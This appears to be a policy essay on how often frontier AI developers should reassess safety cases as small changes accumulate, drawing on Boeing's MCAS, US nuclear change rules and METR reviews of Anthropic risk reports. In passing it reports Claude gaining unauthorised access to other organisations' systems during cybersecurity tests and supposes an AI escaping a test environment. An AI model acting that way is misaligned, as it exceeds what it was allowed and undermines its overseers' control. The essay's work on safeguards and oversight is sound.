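Boeing had mentioned MCAS to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, as early as May 2012, at a technical briefing. Two lines of text in the 482 slides were about MCAS, according to a timeline from the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported by Insurance Journal (2020). Boeing presented MCAS as a minor modification to an existing system, and at the time it worked only at higher speeds.

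In 2016 Boeing decided that MCAS had to work across a wide range of speeds. It also significantly increased the system's ability to lower the nose, but didn't submit certification documents to the FAA on these changes, according to AIN (2020), an aviation news service. The FAA's flight test staff knew about the changes, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need told the inspector general that they didn't.

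Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reported that Boeing didn't rerun its own safety assessments on the updated software either. Those assessments depended partly on how fast pilots would react. Certain failures count as "catastrophic" if pilots need at least ten seconds to counter them, and the manufacturer must then add specific safeguards. Boeing concluded that pilots could counter an MCAS failure in four seconds or less, which helped put it in the milder "major" category. Giving MCAS more power over the aircraft was a good reason to reopen that judgement.

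The design had several weaknesses that made each other worse. The safety issues the FAA (2022) lists include the system's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands after a reset, and how much control it had. A faulty sensor would matter much less if the software could move the nose only slightly and only once.

The MCAS case is better evidence that an early classification can stay in place after the design changes than that tiny changes add up, because the 2016 expansion was large. A panel of international regulators found that the description Boeing gave the FAA lacked full details of when MCAS activated and how far it could push the nose down, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*. An FAA engineer working from that description had little reason to ask for another review.

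This happened even though Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, according to the inspector general's office, DOT OIG. The office concluded that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The Columbian reported that the office found the process inadequate for assessing new systems on updated versions of older aircraft. AI developers face a similar risk when they present a new model as an update to one they have already assessed.

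One precaution is to record the limits behind each "minor" label. If a developer calls a tool low-risk because the model can use it for at most ten minutes, the entry should state that limit. An engineer who later raises it to ten hours would then know that the label no longer applies.

### The American nuclear rule on "minimal" changes

Since 1962 a rule known as 10 CFR 50.59 has let the operators of US nuclear plants make some changes without asking the NRC first. The current text, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, gives eight criteria, and a change that meets any of them needs a licence amendment before the operator makes it. Four of them cover "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency or consequences of accidents, or in the likelihood or consequences of equipment failures. The others cover:

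- a new type of accident
- an equipment failure with a new result
- a change to, or breach of, a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
- a departure from the method of analysis in the plant's safety report.

The old version of the rule required approval if a change "may" increase the probability or consequences of an accident. Read strictly, this meant operators had to prove there would be no increase at all. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) relaxed the test to "minimal" increases and set a numerical limit for radiation doses. Without approval, a change may use up at most 10% of the remaining margin between the dose the operator calculates for an accident and the legal limit. If the calculated dose to the thyroid is 50 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the limit is 300, the margin is 250, so one change may add up to 25 rem. For many accidents, the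 NRC also has a lower guideline value, which the total dose may not exceed without NRC approval.

The NRC requires operators to judge each change against the plant as it now stands, not as it was when first licensed. This gives them an accurate picture of what the change will affect. But it also renews the 10% allowance every time. An operator that starts with a margin M and uses the full allowance n times has

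M × 0.9ⁿ

left. Seven changes use up just over half the margin, and twenty-two use up 90%.

Graham Wallis, a member of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, raised this objection before the rule took effect. In comments attached to the committee's *Proposed Final Rule* (1999), he warned that repeated 10% cuts eventually reduce a margin to practically nothing, and suggested that the NRC might say openly that it was letting plants approach the limits at a manageable rate. He also pointed out that the margins existed because predictions were uncertain, and said he had seen no argument that the uncertainty had shrunk. The committee as a whole thought the 10% figure was not sufficiently justified. Some members were less worried, because the guideline value limits the total no matter how many changes an operator makes.

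Those members were right that a fixed ceiling stops the accumulation, but it doesn't make anyone examine the total before it reaches the ceiling. In one of the NRC's examples, a change raises the calculated dose from a fuel-handling accident from 25 rem to 65. The operator needs approval because the increase of 40 rem exceeds the 27.5 allowed. But two unrelated changes, from 25 to 50 and then from 50 to 65, would each pass the dose test, since 65 is below the guideline value of 75.

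In its proposal, the NRC (1998) said it was concerned that several "minimal" changes could together produce an unacceptable result, and it wanted operators to report how each change affected probabilities, consequences and margins. Many commenters called this burdensome, and some said they would have to put numbers on increases they had judged only in words. The NRC dropped the requirement from the final rule. Operators still have to keep the safety report up to date and send the agency summaries of their changes. The updated report shows the current total for doses, but the rule doesn't require anyone to add up increases expressed as judgements like "slightly more likely to fail".

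AI developers could usefully copy two other parts of the rule. One is its ban on offsetting a riskier change with a safer one. The NRC (2021) tells its inspectors that an operator can't avoid review of one change by pointing to another that adds safety, unless the two are linked and can't function separately. Under the same rule, a developer couldn't avoid review of a new command-line tool by pointing to a separate improvement to the filter.

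The other is its control over methods of analysis. Without that control, an operator could make its next change fit within the limits by first switching to a more favourable calculation. An AI developer could do much the same by replacing its break-in exercises with easier ones shortly before a big update.

### When the baseline itself is out of date

Judging changes against the existing plant works only if the operator keeps an accurate description of it. At San Onofre in California, inspectors found many changes to the steam generators over 25 years that the plant's safety report didn't reflect, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*. The plant had submitted six updates to that report in ten years, but NRC staff had documented reviews of only two.

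Southern California Edison, which ran the plant, replaced the steam generators in 2010 and 2011. It relied on 10 CFR 50.59 for most of the work instead of seeking a licence amendment. In January 2012 one of the new generators began to leak. The release of radiation was tiny, but the company found unexpected wear in more than a hundred tubes. It permanently closed both reactors in 2013.

NRC staff disagreed about how much 10 CFR 50.59 had to do with the steam generator tube degradation at San Onofre. A former senior official in the region told the NRC's inspector general that the company should have asked for a license amendment, and that the agency would not have approved the design. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) called the problems with the rule "tangential to the technical cause", which was a design error.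 San Onofre is therefore good evidence that records fall behind, but weaker evidence that better records would have saved the plant.

AI developers can lose track of their baseline more easily, because different teams change different parts of an AI product at different speeds. A developer should keep a full copy of the assessed version, including its weights, prompts, tools, filter settings and access rules. Otherwise, a year later, it may not be able to reconstruct the system its safety argument described.

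### Legal tests for a modified AI model

Under the state laws, a developer uses its own framework to decide when a model is "substantially modified" and needs a new report. Unless the framework names a baseline, the developer could compare each version only with the one before it and never count a change as substantial.

The EU code is stricter on this point. Its exception for unchanged models depends on a comparison with the last Model Report, so small changes since that report count together. But that report may have been a partial update, and then the comparison starts from a version that never had its own full assessment.

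A compute threshold for modifications would be easy to get around if it applied to each modification separately. Suppose a law treated a modified model as new only if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. A company could make five modifications of 30% each, using 150% of the original compute in total, without ever passing the threshold. California's law already counts later fine-tuning towards the compute threshold that determines which models it covers. Lawmakers could use a similar running total to decide when a modified model needs a new assessment.

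### Four remedies and how developers could game them

| Remedy | When a full reassessment falls due | What it handles well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Measured change since the last one passes a limit | Steady gains in skill | Anything the tests don't measure |
| Running total | Points for all changes add up to a set budget | Changes of different kinds | Changes nobody records, and interactions |
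| Cap on updates | The developer has shipped a set number of updates | Updates that all look harmless | One update with many changes in it |
| Calendar backstop | A set time has passed | Forgotten changes and changes outside the company | Rapid accumulation between dates |

A developer could game a fixed baseline by calling a partial review "full", which would move the baseline forward and restart the count. It could also choose a flattering comparison. If it reran the old model with this year's tools, the old scores would rise and the comparison would leave out the gain from the tools. A fair comparison is between the whole system customers had at the last full reassessment and the one they have now. When the developer improves its exercises, it should run the old set alongside the new one for at least one round, so that a change in the test doesn't hide a change in the model.

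For a running total, the developer needs a common scale. With a fourfold limit, it can charge each update

ln(gain)/ln 4

of the budget. A 1.15-fold gain uses about 10%, so the tenth update exhausts it. The developer has to set the charges for other changes by judgement. It might decide, for instance, that a new tool uses 20% of the budget and looser access rules 30%. The numbers would be rough, but they would force somebody to notice that a tool, an access change and five small updates had used up the whole budget.

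The obvious way to cheat is to score a change at zero, but splitting a change into smaller ones also works if the scheme ignores very small changes. If gains below 5% didn't count, a developer could ship 36 updates of 4% each and reach a 4.1-fold gain without using any points. The developer should therefore record every change, even the smallest, and have someone outside the product team rescore a random sample. The developer also shouldn't get points back for safety improvements, for the same reason that nuclear operators can't offset one change against another. A better filter may justify a larger budget at the next full reassessment, when reviewers can examine the whole argument.

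A cap on the number of updates is hard to dispute because it needs no scoring. Combined with a limit on the size of each update, it also limits the total change. Five updates of at most 1.15-fold each can't raise effective compute by more than about twofold. But a cap gives developers a reason to put more into each update, and the GPT-4o case suggests that interactions arise when changes are bundled. It could also discourage repairs, since a team with one update left might hold back a fix for the filter. Exempting urgent safety fixes would solve that problem, but some developers would then label ordinary updates as urgent safety fixes to avoid the cap.

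A fixed review date catches changes that nobody listed. British chemical regulators use their five-year review for this purpose, and Anthropic's former six-month rule did the same for fine-tuning gains the company couldn't measure. How well this works depends on how fast changes accumulate. One 1.15-fold update a month produces a 2.3-fold total change by a six-month review, but one a week produces more than a fourfold change after ten weeks and about a 38-fold change by the review.

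Developers can weaken a fixed review interval by letting a partial update reset the time until the next full review. They can also hold back their riskiest changes until the day after a review, which leaves the longest possible time before anyone examines those changes together. An outside reviewer could make this delay less useful by choosing some review dates at random, without warning the product team.

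## What would a workable schedule for frontier AI look like, and what would it cost?

A workable schedule for a frontier AI developer would probably combine fixed intervals with event triggers. The developer would run light checks every night and recheck the affected premises before adding a tool or widening access. It would redo the whole argument before each major release, whenever small changes had added up to a set limit, and at least every six months. Most of these parts appear in published proposals, but rarely with reasons for the numbers chosen. Outside reviews of even part of a safety argument have taken two to three months, which limits how often a developer can redo the whole argument properly.

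### What the proposals suggest

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes linking the claims in a safety case to indicators that the developer monitors. In the software-writing example, the developer could link the nightly break-in score to the claim that the model lacks the dangerous skill, and the number of unverified accounts to the claim about access. If either number changed, the developer would know which claim to recheck. Buhl and colleagues expect a similar benefit from writing the argument out, because people can then see how the failure of one safeguard affects the safety of the whole system. Neither approach helps with a danger that nobody has thought to include, so both still need a fixed review date.

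METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has a more detailed schedule. It is a template based mainly on the EU code and, to a lesser extent, California's SB 53. A developer that adopted it would run light checks:

- at each doubling of effective compute
- after each stage of training that follows pretraining
- before giving more teams access to the model, giving the model new tools, or using it for significant internal operations
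- when the model shows new abilities on benchmarks.

Most of these checks happen before any customer uses the model. The developer would do a full assessment before putting the model on the market, after any material change, and every six months for its most capable models, with the same three exceptions as the EU code. METR doesn't recommend the template as a good schedule, and says it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. METR left a blank where a developer should justify its choice of trigger points.

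The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote on California's law describes a "trust but verify" approach. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check what they say. This makes sense when nobody knows the right review interval. But officials can't check whether a company kept to its schedule unless it committed to a specific one.

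Frequent releases would make any of these schedules expensive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests in a footnote that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so a developer wouldn't need a new one for every release. A developer that shipped ten similar models a year could then do one full reassessment and ten light checks.

Each light check would have to show that the new model belonged in the category, so the category would need written limits. For the software-writing model, these might be a break-in score of no more than 20 out of 200, the same filter, the same tools and the same approved customers. A limit on skill alone wouldn't be enough, because a less capable model can be easier to jailbreak. The saving also carries a risk, because a false premise in the shared analysis would affect all ten models.

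### How long the evidence takes

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covered one section of Anthropic's February report, which was more than a hundred pages long. METR started on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered the review on 27 April, 52 days after starting. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover.

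The August report was longer, at 186 pages according to SiliconANGLE, and Anthropic devoted roughly sixty of them to misalignment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, 83 days after the report and 113 days after its coverage date of 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. At METR's estimated rate of progress, the time horizon of the best models would have doubled between the coverage date and the review.

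These dates make Anthropic's 30-day target for formal outside reviews look ambitious. Even the 30 days Anthropic allows between the coverage date and publication now seem long to thezvi, though thezvi thinks they would have been fine a year earlier.

A developer can get evidence faster, but it tends to be weaker. METR found that Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. They had to say whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50%", which covers both 1% and 49%. Five first gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR thought that contacting them could push people towards answers that implied less risk.

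METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had by then used the model for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. That was better evidence than the survey, but it didn't exist when Anthropic released the model.

Trials with people are slower still. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience on tasks that together model the process of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Full attendance would have taken nearly 24,000 hours of participants' time, or about twelve working years.

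Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.7 to 2.6). The AI group also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish it.

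The results came out on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. AI developers had released more capable models by then, including Claude Opus 4.6, so the trial couldn't show how much help the newest models would give. A developer that ran its own trial could use the results before publication, but it would still have to recruit people, wait eight weeks and analyse the data.

A developer could not repeat a trial like this at every review, but it could run one a year and use the results to interpret quicker tests. If the models in the trial gave little help and scored 40 on a biology benchmark, a new model that scored 42 would probably give little help too, but one that scored 70 would need a new trial. This reasoning depends on the benchmark tracking real laboratory work, and Hong and colleagues found a gap between the two.

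The time needed to gather evidence sets a practical minimum for the interval between reassessments. If a full reassessment takes three months, a developer that wants one every month must either run three at once or reuse old results. Anthropic had a similar problem when its three-month cycle took time away from better testing.

Each review takes three months, so its evidence is already three months old when it ends. This limits the value of more frequent reviews, even if they overlap. Moving from six-monthly to monthly reviews would cut the average age of the evidence in use from 6 months to 3.5, but would require six times as many reviews. Keeping the six-monthly schedule and halving the length of each review to six weeks would cut the average age to 4.5 months with no extra reviews.

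Narrow questions can be answered much faster. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, and Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. OpenAI's full technical report on the breach took until 26 August, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar.

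### One year under five schedules

An invented year shows how the schedules compare. The developer of the software-writing model does a full reassessment at month 0, and then three premises fail:

- At month 2, a minor change to the model's tools gives it an ability that the argument assumed it lacked.
- At month 5, a major release improves its hacking skills.
- At month 9, a safeguard fails and causes an incident.

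We assume that reviews are instant, find every fault and lead to immediate repair. A review triggered by the release happens just before customers get the new version. Exposure is the number of months in which at least one premise is false and undiscovered. As in earlier examples, a review costs $2 million and a year of exposure causes $64 million of harm.

| Schedule | Reviews in the year | Exposure | Total cost | Exposure if nobody notices the failure at month 9 | Total cost in that case |
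|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 | 10 months | $55 million | 10 months | $55 million |
| Every six months | 2 | 7 months | $41 million | 7 months | $41 million |
| Releases only | 1 | 6 months | $34 million | 6 months | $34 million |
| Hybrid: release, incident or six months since the last review | 2 | 3 months | $20 million | 5 months | $31 million |
| Hybrid plus a cumulative-change rule | 3 | 1 month | $11 million | 3 months | $22 million |

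A yearly review finds all three faults at month 12, ten months after the first one appeared. Six-monthly reviews find two at month 6 and the third at month 12. Under the hybrid schedule, the release review at month 5 finds the tool change, and the incident triggers another review at month 9. The cumulative-change rule, which adds up small changes since the last full reassessment, triggers a review at month 3, so the tool change goes undetected for one month.

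If the failure at month 9 causes no visible incident, only the six-month limit triggers a review under both hybrids. The last review was at month 5, so the next is due at month 11, and the failure lasts two months. Under the schedule based only on releases, the failure lasts until the next release. The table includes exposure only up to month 12.

A developer that used only fixed dates would need far more reviews to match the hybrids. Three faults that arise at random times each go unreviewed for half an interval on average. The developer would have to review every two months to cut the total delay to three months, and about every twenty days to cut it to one month. The shorter interval means eighteen reviews a year, at a cost of $36 million.

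The invented year makes the simple hybrid look better than it is because the release comes soon after the tool change. If the release came at month 8 instead, the tool change would be reviewed at month 6, under the six-month limit. The hybrid would then need three reviews in the original version of the year and have four months of exposure.

### When reviews are slow or miss faults

Suppose each review takes two months and examines the system as it was on the first day. To finish by month 6, a six-monthly review has to start at month 4. It finds the tool change but can't find the fault in the month 5 release, which the developer doesn't discover until month 12. Exposure is ten months, the same as with yearly reviews, even though the developer does twice as many reviews.

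The hybrids lose much of their advantage too. To launch at month 5, the developer must finish the new version and start the review by month 3. The cumulative-change rule also triggers at month 3, so one review covers both and finds the tool change at month 5. The review after the incident lasts from month 9 to month 11. Total exposure is five months with or without the cumulative-change rule, so the rule helps only if it triggers something faster than a two-month review.

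Missed faults increase exposure even more. Suppose reviews are instant again, but each has an independent 50% chance of missing any fault that is present. In the version of the year with a visible incident, average exposure under the hybrid with the cumulative-change rule rises from one month to six and a half, nearly as much as under six-monthly reviews that find every fault. With the same 50% miss rate, the simple hybrid averages just over eight months, and six-monthly reviews just over nine.

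Real reviews don't always have an independent chance of finding each fault. For example, The Next Web described an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters, which monthly reports based on the same incomplete list of platforms would presumably have missed every time.

### Redoing only part of the argument

A partial reassessment rechecks only the premises that a change affects, so it can be much faster than a full one. It works best if the argument is already divided into clear parts. In its August report, Anthropic split the argument about misalignment into eight main claims. One is that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, and another is that harm from known misalignment would probably be mitigated. If the company weakened its monitoring of internal use, it would mainly have to recheck the claims about mitigation.

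One of the eight claims is that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. A partial reassessment is unlikely to test that claim, because reviewers start from a known change and ask what it affects. A partial reassessment therefore shouldn't restart the six-month period.

Suppose a partial reassessment costs $0.4 million. In the invented year, the developer could do partial reassessments at months 3 and 9 and full ones at months 5 and 11. This would cost $4.8 million instead of the $6 million for three full reassessments. If the partial ones found the faults, exposure would still be one month, and the full one at month 11 could find something nobody had noticed.

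Paperwork is another cost. Buhl and colleagues separate the cost of managing risk from the cost of documenting it, and argue that a company already managing its risks well should face little extra cost for managing them. Templates can reduce the cost of documentation, but they also make superficial reassessments easier, so reviewers should check which tests are new.

The table puts the pieces together for the software-writing model.

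| When | What the developer redoes | What happens to the model meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Every night | Light checks on accounts, known jailbreaks and break-in scores | It stays in use |
| Before a new tool, wider access or use by staff | The affected premises, with a test of the complete system | The change waits |
| Before a major release, or when small changes reach the set limit | The whole argument | The release and further changes wait |
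| After an event that contradicts a premise | That premise within days, then the whole argument if the cause is unclear or other premises depend on it | The developer switches off the affected feature |
| Six months after the last full reassessment | The whole argument | It stays in use unless the review is late |

The developer would start the six-monthly review early enough to finish by the due date. It would run human trials separately, about once a year, and use the latest results in each full reassessment.

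### Who may postpone a review?

Somebody will eventually ask to skip a review. In the invented year, a manager might propose at month 3 waiting for the release review at month 5. This would save $2 million but add two months of exposure, which would do about $10.7 million of harm. Because the developer keeps the saving while much of the harm may fall on other people, the person who decides whether to skip a review should not be responsible for the launch.

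Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other companies' models. Staff can report a suspected breach to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and the board gets quarterly updates on these reports. Staff reports could expose a skipped review, but the policy sets out no procedure for asking to postpone one.

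A stricter rule would require written permission from someone outside the product team to postpone a review. The permission would include a reason, expire after a month and appear in the next public report. The developer could also refuse all postponements after an incident that contradicted a premise of the safety argument, since it would already know that part of the argument was false.

### Should the model stay in use?

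Planned changes are easier to handle than incidents, because customers can keep the old version while reviewers examine the new one. In its letter, the Office of Rep. Casar noted that OpenAI had quarantined the research model at the centre of its breach and put its largest planned training run on hold while it validated its safeguards. The office asked whether Anthropic would put comparable training runs or deployments on hold until METR had finished reviewing Anthropic's three incidents. If that review took as long as METR's first review of a Risk Report section, a complete halt would last more than seven weeks.

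In the hypothetical year, two months of exposure cause about $10.7 million in harm. If the model earned $20 million a month, withdrawing it for a two-month review would cost the developer $40 million. Switching off only its command-line access might cost $2 million and remove most of the danger. But average harm is a poor guide when the risk is catastrophic, and a developer might reasonably accept the $40 million loss.

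Switching off one feature works only if the developer knows which premise has failed. After an unexplained escape from a test environment, the developer may not know whether the fault lies in the network, the monitoring or the model. Isolating the whole model is then safer until a quick partial reassessment finds the cause. If that takes nine days, as Anthropic's search of its test records did, the developer loses about $6 million in revenue from the model in the example, and if it takes 52 days, about $34 million.
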